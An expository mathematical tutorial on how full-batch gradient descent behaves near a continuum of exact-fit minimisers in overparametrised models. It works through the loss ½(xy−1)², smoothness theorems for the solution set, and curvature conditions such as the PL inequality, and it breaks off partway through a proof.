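# Gradient descent near a manifold of minimisers: whether it converges, how fast, and to which point

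## The setting, the terms and an example in two parameters

Gradient descent is a method for finding a low point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. Cauchy introduced it almost two centuries ago, and most algorithms for training neural networks are based on it. Training a model means choosing its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that its outputs on a set of training examples come close to known target values. A model with few parameters usually has one best choice or several separate ones, but a model with many parameters often has infinitely many choices that fit the examples perfectly, and these form a continuous curve or surface. The error rises more steeply around some of them than around others, and this steepness limits which ones gradient descent can reach with a given step size.

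### The update and the stability limit

Write w for the list of a model's p parameters, f(w) for the list of its q outputs on all the training examples together, and τ for the list of q target values. The least-squares loss is half the sum of the squared errors:

ℓ(w) = ½‖f(w) − τ‖²

It is zero when the model hits every target exactly and positive otherwise. Its gradient ∇ℓ(w), the vector of its first derivatives, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent moves the parameters the opposite way:

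wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇ℓ(wₜ)

The step size η, or learning rate, is a positive number that the practitioner chooses. It stays constant throughout, as in MacDonald and Vidal (2026), *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size*. Every step uses the whole training set. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, point out that practitioners almost never train networks this way. They use stochastic variants, which estimate the gradient from small random batches of examples. Full-batch gradient descent is still the conceptual basis of those variants, and its starting point and step size completely determine its path.

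How large may η be? MacDonald, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, answer with the simplest loss that has a minimum, ½λw² in a single parameter w, where the positive number λ is the second derivative, or curvature. The gradient is λw, and the update becomes

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηλwₜ = (1 − ηλ)wₜ

The minimum is at zero, so w is the error, and each step multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. After t steps the error is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its initial value. It shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies strictly between −1 and 1, which for positive η and λ means that ηλ is below 2. When ηλ is below 1, the iterates approach the minimum from one side, and when it is exactly 1, they reach the minimum in a single step. Between 1 and 2 they overshoot and land on alternate sides, closer each time. At 2 they alternate between w₀ and −w₀, and above 2 each overshoot is larger than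 the last.

With p parameters, the second derivatives of the loss form a p × p matrix, the Hessian. It is symmetric, so it has p eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in the direction of its eigenvector. On a quadratic loss, the one-variable calculation holds separately in each of these directions. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a quadratic whose curvatures are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the two multipliers are −0.8 and 0.91, and both errors shrink to zero. At η = 0.11 they are −1.2 and 0.89, so the error in the flatter direction still shrinks, but the other grows without bound and the run diverges.

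The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian therefore sets the limit. It is called the sharpness, again written λ, and the condition ηλ < 2 is called the stability limit. Cohen and colleagues use "sharpness" only in this sense, which is all the stability calculation needs, and claim no connection between it and how well a model performs on new data. Other authors use the word for several related quantities, often in arguments about that performance. A quadratic approximates real losses well close to a minimum, so the calculation describes how small errors behave there.

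### More parameters than constraints

Textbook results on fast convergence concern a minimum at which the Hessian is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Such a minimum is isolated, with no other minimiser nearby. For small enough η, every multiplier is between −1 and 1, and gradient descent started close by converges to that point. Rebjock and Boumal explain in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (2023) that these results do not apply when the minimisers form a continuum. Moving along the continuum leaves the loss unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the Hessian cannot be positive definite.

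Counting equations shows when to expect a continuum of minimisers. A perfect fit means f(w) = τ, which is a system of q equations in p unknowns. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, count one equation for every output on every example, so n examples with c outputs each give n × c equations. If there are more equations than parameters, then apart from exceptional cases no exact fit exists and the global minimum is unique. The main question is then whether the algorithm reaches that minimum, as Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026) note in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*. An overparametrised model has more parameters than equations. Just as one linear equation in two unknowns has a line of solutions, we expect such a model to have a continuum of exact fits, so we must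 also ask which one the algorithm reaches.

Cohen and colleagues, for example, trained a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the network has about 657,000 parameters if every unit has a bias term. Fitting all ten outputs exactly for every image imposes 5,000 × 10 = 50,000 constraints. If exact fits exist and the constraints are independent, the solutions form a surface of roughly 607,000 dimensions.

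A large model is not necessarily overparametrised. According to *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026), the language models LLaMA3-8B and OLMo3-7B were trained on 15 trillion and 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) respectively. They have about 8 and 7 billion parameters, so even at one constraint per token, the constraints outnumber the parameters by more than 800 to one. Liu and colleagues allow for an intermediate case, in which a very large model behaves as if it were overparametrised for much of its training although no exact fit exists. The geometry of a continuous solution set applies directly only to models that can fit their training data exactly.

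Under mild conditions, the set of minimisers is a smooth surface, called the minimum manifold, M. At each point of M, the tangent directions run along the surface and the normal directions are perpendicular to it. The codimension of M is the number of independent normal directions, which equals the number of independent constraints. MacDonald and Vidal show that, when the constraints are independent, the Hessian at a point of M has zero curvature in exactly the tangent directions and positive curvature in all the normal ones.

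This splits the stability calculation into two cases. In a normal direction with curvature λ, the multiplier is 1 − ηλ. In a tangent direction it is 1 − η·0 = 1 for any step size, so to this order of approximation a displacement along M neither grows nor shrinks, and nothing pulls the iterates back to a particular minimiser. Chemnitz and colleagues therefore apply the stability test only to the normal directions. They use it to determine at which minimisers on the manifold gradient descent can settle for a given step size, whereas at an isolated minimum the test restricts the step size.

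### The loss ½(xy − 1)²

Two parameters are enough to show all of this. Let

ℓ(x, y) = ½(xy − 1)²

Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, treats the product xy as the output of a two-layer linear network with a single neuron; here the input and target are both 1. There are two unknowns and one equation, so the codimension is 1. According to Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, problems of this kind have served as standard models for studying large steps because they keep several difficulties of real networks, including a non-convex loss and minimisers that extend to infinity.

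The minimisers form the hyperbola xy = 1. Its two branches mirror each other, so we take M to be the one on which x and y are both positive. The gradient is (xy − 1)(y, x), so one step of gradient descent replaces x by x − η(xy − 1)y and y by y − η(xy − 1)x. The gradient is zero only on the hyperbola and at the origin. The origin is a saddle with loss ½, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

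At a point (x, y) of M the tangent direction is (x, −y), because increasing x by a small fraction ε and reducing y by the same fraction changes the product from 1 to 1 − ε², which differs from 1 only to second order. The normal direction is (y, x), which is at right angles to the tangent because xy − yx = 0. The Hessian on M has rows (y², 1) and (1, x²). Multiplying it by (x, −y) gives zero, since xy = 1, and multiplying it by (y, x) gives (x² + y²)(y, x). The curvature along M is therefore 0, and the curvature across it, which is the sharpness, is x² + y². Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, prove the same formula for vectors x and y, with squared lengths in place of x² and y².

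Since xy = 1 on M, the sharpness equals (x − y)² + 2. Its minimum is 2, at the point (1, 1), where x = y. It has no upper bound, because doubling x and halving y preserves the perfect fit, and repeating this makes the minimiser as sharp as one likes. Wang and colleagues call a solution balanced when x and y are of similar size, so in this example balanced means flat. Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, finds that the rate of change of the sharpness along the curve contains the factor x² − y². On the positive branch this factor is zero only at (1, 1), so the sharpness has no other stationary point there at which a drift towards lower sharpness could stall.

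| Minimiser (x, y) | Sharpness x² + y² | Step size must be below |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1.25, 0.8) | 2.20 | 0.91 |
| (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 0.47 |
| (4, 0.25) | 16.06 | 0.12 |

Once η exceeds 1, no point of M meets the stability limit, which agrees with a result that Liang and Montúfar prove for a general target. All these thresholds depend on the scaling of the loss, so comparing a step size with a published threshold requires checking the convention. Chemnitz and colleagues plot the same hyperbola for the loss (1 − xy)², without the factor ½, which doubles every sharpness and halves every step-size limit. Averaging the loss over N training examples instead of summing it divides the sharpness by N.

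Convexity is also no help here, because the points with zero loss form a curve. A convex function is never higher at the midpoint of a segment than the average of its values at the two ends. The points (1.25, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.25) both have zero loss, but their midpoint (1.025, 1.025) has a product of about 1.05 and a positive loss. The same problem arises however close together the two points are, because the segment between them leaves the curve. Liu and colleagues argue that, for overparametrised models in general, the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of a minimiser unless the solution set is flat like a line or a plane.

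During training the parameters are usually near M but not on it. The foot point of the current parameters is the point of M nearest to them, and the line from the foot point to the parameters runs in a normal direction. For example, the parameters (2.025, 0.6) equal (2, 0.5) plus 0.05 times the normal vector (0.5, 2), so their foot point is (2, 0.5) and their distance from M is about 0.10. This description works only close to M. The point (3, 3) has no foot point because it has two nearest minimisers, roughly (2.62, 0.38) and (0.38, 2.62). *Convergence rates for the stochastic gradient descent method for non-convex objective functions* (2019) proves that near a smooth patch of minimisers the nearest point is unique and varies smoothly.

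We can check the stability limit by taking one step from (2.025, 0.6), where the product is 1.215 and the output is therefore too large by 0.215. The sharpness at the foot point is 4.25. For η = 0.1, the one-variable formula predicts that the error is multiplied by 1 − 0.425 = 0.575. The actual step leads to about (2.012, 0.556) and reduces the error to 0.120, a factor of 0.557. For η = 0.5, just over the limit of 0.47, the predicted multiplier is −1.125. The actual step leads to about (1.961, 0.382), where the output is too small by 0.250, so the error has changed sign and grown by a factor of 1.165. Both predictions are slightly off because the loss is not exactly quadratic. The gradient also has a component tangent to M at the foot point, about 4 per cent as large as the normal component, which moves the parameters slightly along the curve towards (1, 1).

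### The questions in order

We can work out the whole geometry of the hyperbola in a few lines of algebra, but for a model with thousands of parameters we have to establish it in steps, each of which depends on the one before.

1. Is the set of minimisers smooth? Without a smooth set there are no tangent and normal directions to work with.
2. How strongly does the loss curve in the normal directions, both on M and at the distance from M at which training takes place?
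3. How fast do the iterates approach M? In the example the single multiplier 1 − ηλ gives the answer for small errors, but a model with many constraints has many normal curvatures, and the smallest of them can hold up the rest.
4. At which minimiser do they end? The tangent multiplier of 1 leaves this open, so the answer depends on the starting point and on small effects such as the 4 per cent above.
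5. What happens if the step is too large for the nearest minimisers, as η = 0.5 is at (2, 0.5)? The quadratic approximation predicts only that the error will grow, and whether the iterates diverge, keep oscillating or move to a flatter part of M depends on higher derivatives of the loss.

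## Checking that the minimisers form a smooth manifold

The solutions of xy = 1 form a smooth curve. If we change the target from 1 to 0, the solutions become the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin and have no single tangent direction there. The regular value theorem from differential geometry gives a condition that excludes such points.

### The regular value theorem

Near a solution, each constraint removes one dimension from the parameter space if small changes to the parameters can move the q outputs independently of one another. The Jacobian J(w) describes the effect of such changes. It is the q × p matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to parameter j. The outputs can move independently when the rows of J(w) are linearly independent, which means that it has rank q ("full row rank").

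Let f be a smooth map from p parameters to q outputs. If J(w) has rank q at every w with f(w) = τ, then τ is called a regular value of f, and the set of solutions is either empty or a smooth manifold of dimension p − q. The tangent directions at w are the vectors v with J(w)v = 0.

The proof uses the implicit function theorem. If J has rank q at a solution, then q of its columns are independent, and the theorem gives the corresponding q parameters as smooth functions of the other p − q near that solution. The other p − q parameters are then local coordinates on the solution set. For the product xy, the Jacobian is the single row (y, x), which is zero only at the origin, where xy = 0. Every target except 0 is therefore a regular value, and the solutions of xy = 1 have dimension 2 − 1 = 1.

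Full row rank is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the training set contains the same example twice, with the same label. The Jacobian then has two identical rows (y, x) and rank 1 instead of 2, yet the solutions still form the hyperbola. The constant-rank theorem covers this case. If J has the same rank r throughout a neighbourhood of the solution set, the solutions form a manifold of dimension p − r, so a repeated constraint reduces the dimension only once. Constant rank on the solution set alone is not enough. The equation (xy)² = 0 has the same two crossing axes as solutions, and its Jacobian 2xy(y, x) has rank 0 on the axes but rank 1 everywhere else, so the theorem does not apply.

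### Cooper's theorem

For a large network, nobody can examine the Jacobian at every solution. Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, avoids the need to do so by allowing a tiny change to the labels. The theorem covers any architecture whose outputs depend smoothly on the parameters, trained with a squared-error loss and with more parameters than data points. The proof has four steps.

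1. Stack the residuals f(w) − τ into one map H from the parameters to a list of q numbers. The loss is zero exactly where H(w) = 0.
2. If 0 is a regular value of H, the regular value theorem gives the result at once.
3. If it is not, apply Sard's theorem: for a sufficiently smooth map, the values that are not regular fill zero volume. Regular values therefore exist as close to 0 as we like, and we pick one, r.
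4. Add r to the labels. The new residual map is H − r, and 0 is a regular value of it.

So after an arbitrarily small change to the labels, the minimum set M is either empty or a smooth manifold. Its dimension is p − q, which Cooper writes as n − d, or as n − ℓd if the network has ℓ outputs, where n is the number of parameters and d is the number of data points. Cooper (2020) points out in *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks* that the manifold may consist of several separate parts. The hyperbola, for example, has two branches.

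"Sufficiently smooth" means that f has p − q + 1 continuous derivatives. Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Noise of Machine Learning Type*, restates the theorem with this condition, and the theorem holds for almost every choice of labels. For the CIFAR-10 network with 657,000 parameters and 50,000 constraints, the condition requires about 607,000 derivatives. An infinitely differentiable activation such as tanh satisfies it.

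Cooper's conclusion holds "generically", so it can fail for some label vectors. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) identifies these as exactly the outputs that the network produces at parameters where J loses rank. They fill zero volume, so labels with continuous measurement noise avoid them with probability one. But class labels coded as 0 and 1 have no such noise, and neither do labels generated by another network, so a particular dataset of either kind can be an exception. For the product xy, the only exception is 0, which is an ordinary label value.

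A tiny perturbation also leaves the problem close to a singular one. On the curve xy = τ with τ positive, the minimum sharpness x² + y² is 2τ. A target of τ = 0.01 gives a smooth curve, but the sharpness at (0.1, 0.1) is only 0.02. With η = 0.1, each step near that point reduces a small error by 0.2 per cent, compared with 20 per cent near (1, 1) when τ = 1.

### Whether an exact fit exists

The theorem allows M to be empty. For example, the model x² + y² has two parameters, but no choice of them produces the output −1. Counting parameters is therefore not enough to show that a network can fit its data, and Cooper proves separately, with an explicit construction, that it can.

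The construction uses one hidden layer with as many units as there are data points, and an activation that is zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones. We project the inputs onto a line where they become distinct numbers, sort them, and set the threshold of unit j just below the j-th number. Unit j then outputs zero on all earlier points and a positive value on the j-th. The matrix of activations, with one row per point and one column per unit, is therefore lower triangular with a nonzero diagonal. This makes it invertible, so we can fit every label by solving one linear system for the output weights. In a deeper network, one unit per layer can carry the projected input forward, and only the last hidden layer needs to be as wide as the number of points.

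Constantinescu and Popescu (2024), in *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks*, extend the result to almost any activation that is not affine (a straight line). If the activation is not a polynomial, one hidden layer of the same width is enough. Polynomial activations can need more depth. For example, with a quadratic activation and a single input, a one-hidden-layer network of any width computes a quadratic function, so it cannot fit four points unless they lie on one parabola. Adding layers raises the degree, which lets the network fit them.

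These widths are sufficient but far from typical. Cooper's 2020 paper puts the width in the most realistic regime at around the square root of the number of data points. The CIFAR-10 network has 200 units in its last hidden layer for 5,000 images, so the construction does not apply to it. To find out whether it can fit the data exactly, we have to train it and see whether the loss approaches zero.

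### Testing a solution numerically

Once training reaches a very small loss, we can test the rank of J at that point. The tangent kernel K = JJᵀ is a symmetric q × q matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and J has full row rank exactly when the smallest eigenvalue of K is positive. For the product xy, K is the single number x² + y², which is also the sharpness on the hyperbola.

A positive smallest eigenvalue guarantees smoothness only near the tested point, and a larger eigenvalue extends the guarantee further. Let s be the square root of this eigenvalue. The Jacobian can lose rank only if it changes by at least s, so if it changes by at most β per unit of distance, it keeps full rank at all parameters closer than s/β to the tested point. In the example, β is 1 and s is √(x² + y²), so this radius equals the distance to the origin, the only point where the rank drops. The tested point need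 not lie on M, so the last iterate of a run can serve, provided that M passes within this radius.

For 50,000 constraints, K has 2.5 billion entries and takes about 20 gigabytes in double precision. Using a subset of the examples gives a smaller matrix, whose smallest eigenvalue is at least as large as that of K. If that eigenvalue is zero, the full Jacobian lacks full row rank, but a positive value doesn't prove that it has full row rank. Rounding errors also make it hard to tell zero from a small positive number, so it helps to compare the smallest eigenvalue with the largest.

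The test at the end of the run is still necessary, although a result in Wang (2026), *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, comes close to replacing it. The result covers networks built from analytic functions (those that equal their own power series near every point), including transformers whose last feedforward block has more hidden units than there are constraints. After an arbitrarily small rescaling of the network's layers, the smallest eigenvalue of K is positive for almost all parameters and inputs. Under further conditions, which exclude finitely many step sizes, it is also positive at every iterate of gradient descent. But M has a lower dimension than the parameter space and therefore has zero volume, so the eigenvalue could still be zero everywhere on M. It could also shrink towards zero as the iterates approach M, a possibility that Wang explicitly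 allows for.

### How smoothness fails

For the target 0, K is positive everywhere on the two axes except at the origin, where it is zero. Foot points are not always unique near the origin, because (ε, ε) has two nearest minimisers, (ε, 0) and (0, ε), however small ε > 0 is. Gradient descent is also slow near the origin, because the loss there grows more slowly than quadratically.

At the origin, both weights of the model's only hidden unit are zero, which disconnects the unit from both the input and the output. *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the same mechanism for a different set of equations, those for the quantities that training with very small steps conserves. The Jacobian of these equations loses rank when zero weights disconnect some hidden neurons from both the input and the output, leaving an effective sub-network.

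#### A teacher smaller than the student

Theorists often train a student network to reproduce labels generated by a teacher network. If the student has more neurons than the teacher, each extra neuron can either combine with another to reproduce one teacher neuron or contribute nothing to the output. These two cases give solution sets of different dimensions.

Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, work through a student with two exponential neurons, a₁exp(w₁·x) + a₂exp(w₂·x), and a teacher with one, a\*exp(w\*·x). The input x has two components, so the student has six parameters. It reproduces the teacher exactly in three ways:

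- Both neurons copy the teacher's weights, w₁ = w₂ = w\*, and split its output so that a₁ + a₂ = a\*. These solutions form a line.
- The first neuron copies the teacher and the second has a₂ = 0, which leaves its two weights w₂ free. These solutions form a plane.
- The neurons exchange roles, which gives another plane.

The line meets each plane at a point. With six parameters and five samples, one would expect a solution set of dimension 6 − 5 = 1, and by Cooper's theorem an arbitrarily small change to the labels would produce a set of that dimension. The unperturbed labels, however, give two-dimensional planes.

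On the line, a change in a₁ has the same effect on the outputs as an equal change in a₂, and changes in w₁ and w₂ have proportional effects. The rank of J is therefore at most 3, so at least three independent directions leave the outputs unchanged to first order, although the line has only one tangent direction. On the planes, the rank is 4 at almost every point, which leaves two such directions, both tangent to the plane. Luo and colleagues accordingly prove that, with five or more samples, the loss has positive curvature in every normal direction at almost every point on the planes and at no point on the line.

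With five samples, the smallest eigenvalue of K is zero on all three pieces, but only the line lacks the curvature that later steps need. So when the eigenvalue test fails, it is worth comparing p minus the rank of J with the dimension of the solution set, if symmetry or an explicit formula gives that dimension. If the two numbers agree and the set is smooth near the point, the analysis can continue.

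#### ReLU networks

The ReLU activation returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it has a kink at zero. These kinks divide parameter space into regions, and the theorems apply only inside each region. Musat notes that the non-smooth points have zero volume, but solution sets can still pass through them. For example, take a model that adds two ReLU units with inputs x and y, and let the target be 1. Its solutions are the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a vertical ray down from (1, 0), and a horizontal ray to the left from (0, 1). Together they form a bent line with corners at (1, 0) and (0, 1). K is 2 inside the segment and 1 along the rays, so the eigenvalue test does not detect the corners. For ReLU networks we must also check that no unit has an input at or very near zero on any training example.

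Extra neurons can make the set of minimisers branch. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) studies student networks that sum ReLU neurons without output weights, with the loss averaged over all Gaussian inputs instead of a finite sample. The teacher's neurons are orthogonal to one another. At every global minimum, each student neuron is a non-negative multiple of one teacher neuron, and the multiples belonging to each teacher neuron add up to 1. If the student and teacher have equal numbers of neurons, the minima are isolated. If the student has one extra neuron, set to zero, that neuron can grow in the direction of any teacher neuron while the student neuron that matches that teacher neuron shrinks to compensate. With three teacher neurons, three segments of minimisers therefore meet at this point, and no smooth curve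 contains all three.

ReLU networks with output weights also have a continuous symmetry. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number γ and dividing its outgoing weights by γ leaves the network's function unchanged. Doubling x and halving y to move along the hyperbola is the same operation with γ = 2. Minimisers with an active neuron therefore form a continuum, even with unlimited data. In a network with one hidden layer, the symmetry also limits the rank of J, wherever J exists, to at most p minus the number of active neurons. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) gives the whole solution set for a ReLU student and a smaller ReLU teacher. The set is a union of pieces in which some neurons match the teacher up to the factor γ, some are inactive, and others cancel one another.

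#### Logistic loss

With logistic loss there may be no minimisers. For one example with label +1 and model output z, the loss is log(1 + exp(−z)), which is positive for every finite z and approaches zero only as z goes to infinity. If some linear classifier separates the two classes, multiplying its weights by ever larger numbers drives the total loss towards zero without reaching it. The same happens in a neural network that classifies every example correctly and can scale up its output. Wojtowytsch notes that cross-entropy, the version for several classes, is also never zero. Overparametrised models typically separate their training data, so M does not exist here and the convergence analysis for points near M does not apply.

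Replacing the labels with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 makes the targets finite again. For example, a target probability of 0.9 makes the best output log 9, about 2.2. If the model can produce the required output on every example, the minimisers again solve equations of the form f(w) = τ, and the tests above apply.

### Manifolds without bounds

Even where M is smooth, it is usually unbounded and therefore not compact. Wojtowytsch proves this for models that can fit one more point than the training set contains, provided that the outputs change at a bounded rate as the parameters vary. For any input outside the training set, and any output we choose for it, some exact fit of the training data produces that output. Very different outputs require parameters that are far apart, so M contains points arbitrarily far from each other.

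A continuous positive function has a positive minimum on a compact set, but it can come arbitrarily close to zero on an unbounded one. For example, the solutions for a single exponential neuron a·exp(w) with target 0 form the line a = 0. The Jacobian with respect to (a, w) is (exp(w), a·exp(w)), which is never zero, so every solution passes the test. But K on the line equals exp(2w), which is 1 at w = 0 and about 0.00005 at w = −5. According to Wojtowytsch, a uniform lower bound would require the gradients of the individual outputs to stay away from zero and from linear dependence all along M.

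On the hyperbola, the problem is instead that K grows without bound, so rates and step-size limits must be computed from the part of M that a run can reach. A fixed step size can make that part bounded, and Chemnitz and colleagues accordingly mark stable and unstable sections on their plot of the curve. For the loss ½(xy − 1)² and η = 0.3, the minimisers within the stability limit have x between about 0.39 and 2.55, and K lies between 2 and 6.67 there.

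## Measuring the curvature of the loss on the manifold and near it

On the hyperbola, x² + y² is both the tangent kernel K and the curvature of the loss across M. With q constraints, K is a q × q matrix, and on M its eigenvalues are the curvatures in the q normal directions. The smallest eigenvalue also gives a lower bound on the gradient, which holds at points off M too.

### The Hessian on M

Write r = f(w) − τ for the list of residuals, so that the loss is ½‖r‖². Its gradient is Jᵀr, and differentiating again gives the Hessian:

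H(w) = JᵀJ + r₁∇²f₁ + … + r_q∇²f_q

Here ∇²fᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of output i. On M every residual is zero, so H = JᵀJ, and first derivatives of the model are enough to find the curvature of the loss.

The curvature in a unit direction v is vᵀJᵀJv = ‖Jv‖². It is zero exactly when Jv = 0, which is the condition for v to be tangent to M. For the normal directions, take an eigenvector u of K with a positive eigenvalue κ. Since K = JJᵀ,

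JᵀJ(Jᵀu) = Jᵀ(JJᵀu) = κJᵀu

so Jᵀu is an eigenvector of the Hessian with the same eigenvalue. If J has full row rank, K supplies q positive eigenvalues in this way, and the other p − q eigenvalues of the Hessian are zero. This saves a lot of memory. For the CIFAR-10 network, the full Hessian would take about 3.5 terabytes in double precision, compared with 20 gigabytes for K.

### The PL inequality

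The same matrix determines how large the gradient is for a given loss:

‖∇ℓ‖² = rᵀJJᵀr = rᵀKr ≥ μ‖r‖² = 2μℓ

where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality. Liu and colleagues derive it in this way for any set of parameters on which the eigenvalues of K stay above μ. The set can include points far from M. An immediate consequence is that a region with positive μ contains no saddles and no local minima with positive loss, because the gradient can vanish only where the loss does. The inequality also leads to a convergence rate.

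The example has only one constraint, so the inequality becomes an equality, ‖∇ℓ‖² = 2(x² + y²)ℓ. The inequality therefore holds with μ = 1 everywhere outside the unit circle. Every point of the hyperbola is at least √2 from the origin, so every point within 0.41 of M lies outside the circle. At the origin K is zero and the inequality fails, since the gradient vanishes there while the loss is ½.

Published constants follow different conventions. Liu and colleagues write the condition as ‖∇ℓ‖² ≥ μℓ, and Wojtowytsch also omits the factor 2, so a loss that satisfies the inequality above with constant μ satisfies theirs with constant 2μ.

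#### Estimating μ

Dividing the squared gradient norm by twice the loss gives rᵀKr/‖r‖², a weighted average of the eigenvalues of K. This ratio takes almost no extra computation during training and is an upper bound on μ at the current parameters. It can be far above μ if the residuals lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

A lower bound is harder to get. K is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, one per layer, so the smallest eigenvalue of the last layer's matrix is a lower bound on that of K. For the CIFAR-10 network this bound is zero, because there are 5,000 images and the last layer's matrix has rank at most 201 for each output (200 units in the last hidden layer plus a bias). A positive μ therefore requires the matrices of the earlier layers.

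The last operation in a network can also reduce μ. Liu and colleagues show that applying an invertible transformation to the outputs multiplies μ by at least the square of the transformation's smallest stretching factor. A sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, has slope 0.25 where its output is 0.5 but only 0.0099 where its output is 0.99. With squared-error loss and targets of 0.99, the sigmoid can therefore cut μ by a factor of about 10,000.

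Once we know μ at one point, we can extend the bound to a ball in the same way as the rank test. If s is the smallest singular value of J at that point and J changes by at most β per unit of distance, the smallest eigenvalue of K at distance d is at least (s − βd)², as long as βd < s. Starting from (1, 1), where s = √2 and β = 1, this guarantees μ = 1 out to a distance of 0.41. Liu and colleagues use a cruder bound based on the largest second derivative of any single output. It gives 0.29 for the same point, and in general its radius is smaller by a factor of √q. Their bound is still enough for wide networks. If the output layer is linear and every hidden layer has at least m units, the second derivatives near a random initialisation shrink roughly like 1/√m, so K hardly changes within a ball of fixed radius.

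#### When the smallest eigenvalue is zero

Suppose again that the training set contains the same example twice with the same label. The loss of the running example becomes (xy − 1)², and K has the eigenvalues 0 and 2(x² + y²). The bound with μ = 0 is useless, but the PL inequality still holds with constant 2(x² + y²), because the two residuals are always equal, so they have no component along the eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. Rebjock and Boumal cover the general case, in which J has constant rank near M and the smallest positive eigenvalue of K replaces μ.

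Whether a zero eigenvalue of K can stop gradient descent at a positive loss depends on the labels. If the two copies have the labels 1 and −1, the residuals at (1, 0) are −1 and 1. Their contributions to the gradient cancel, so gradient descent stays at that point and the loss remains 1. Liu and colleagues prove that wherever K has a zero eigenvalue, some choice of labels makes the gradient vanish at a positive loss.

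Cross-entropy fails for a different reason. For the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−z)), the gradient with respect to the output z shrinks in proportion to the loss as z grows, so its square shrinks much faster than the loss. At z = 5 the loss is 0.0067 and the squared gradient is 0.000045, so the PL constant can be at most 0.0033, and this bound tends to zero as z grows. Wojtowytsch shows that no rescaling can fix this. If a non-negative loss satisfies the PL inequality and its gradient changes at a bounded rate, the path of gradient flow has finite length and ends at a point of zero loss, but cross-entropy is never zero at any finite point.

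### Four equivalent conditions

The PL inequality is one of several conditions that optimisation theorists use in place of a positive definite Hessian. Let d(w) be the distance from w to M. Each of the following holds near a minimiser with some constant μ > 0:

- **Morse–Bott:** the minimisers form a smooth manifold, and the curvature in every normal direction is at least μ.
- **PL:** ‖∇ℓ(w)‖² ≥ 2μℓ(w).
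- **Error bound:** ‖∇ℓ(w)‖ ≥ μd(w).
- **Quadratic growth:** ℓ(w) ≥ ½μd(w)².

For the quadratic ½λw², all four hold with μ = λ. Only the Morse–Bott property mentions a manifold, and the other three make sense for a set of minimisers of any shape. Rebjock and Boumal prove that if the loss has two continuous derivatives, the four are nevertheless equivalent near a minimiser. The implications between them differ in the smoothness they require and in what happens to the constant:

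| Implication | Continuous derivatives | New constant | Earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL ⇒ quadratic growth | 1 | μ | known |
| PL ⇒ error bound | 1 | μ | known |
| Error bound ⇒ quadratic growth | 1 | μ | known |
| Error bound ⇒ PL | 1, and gradient changes at rate at most L | μ²/L | known |
| Error bound ⇒ PL | 2 | just below μ | known with μ²/L |
| Morse–Bott ⇒ quadratic growth | 2 | just below μ | known |
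| Quadratic growth ⇒ error bound | 2 | just below μ | only for convex losses or with no control of the constant |
| PL ⇒ Morse–Bott | 2 | μ | only for analytic losses |

"Just below μ" means that any constant smaller than μ works in a sufficiently small neighbourhood. Near (1, 1), for instance, the curvature on M is 2, but K is only 1.62 at (0.9, 0.9) and 1.96 at (0.99, 0.99). A constant just below μ can be much larger than μ²/L. Wojtowytsch's derivation of the PL inequality from the normal curvatures also gives the square of the smallest curvature divided by the largest. With normal curvatures between 1 and 100, that is 0.01, whereas Rebjock and Boumal get any constant below 1.

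#### The proof

The argument is circular. Let w̄ be the foot point of w, and let v = w − w̄ be the displacement, with length d.

1. *From Morse–Bott to quadratic growth.* Close to M the loss is ½vᵀHv plus terms smaller than d², with H taken at w̄. Since v is normal, vᵀHv is at least μd².
2. *From quadratic growth to the error bound.* A small step of length t from M in a normal direction ends at distance t from M, up to terms smaller than t. Quadratic growth therefore forces vᵀHv ≥ μ‖v‖², and hence ‖Hv‖ ≥ μ‖v‖, for every normal v. The gradient at w is Hv plus terms smaller than d, so its length is at least almost μd.
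3. *From the error bound to PL.* The loss is about ½vᵀHv, which is at most ½‖v‖‖Hv‖, or about ½d‖∇ℓ‖. The error bound replaces d by ‖∇ℓ‖/μ, and the result is ‖∇ℓ‖²/(2μ).
4. *From PL to Morse–Bott.* This is the hard step, because we have to prove that the minimisers form a manifold.

The last step uses the Hessian at a minimiser. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ > 0, the loss at distance t is about ½λt² and the squared gradient is about λ²t². The PL inequality then gives λ ≥ μ, so no eigenvalue lies strictly between 0 and μ. Eigenvalues vary continuously and can't cross this gap, so nearby minimisers all have the same number k of positive eigenvalues.

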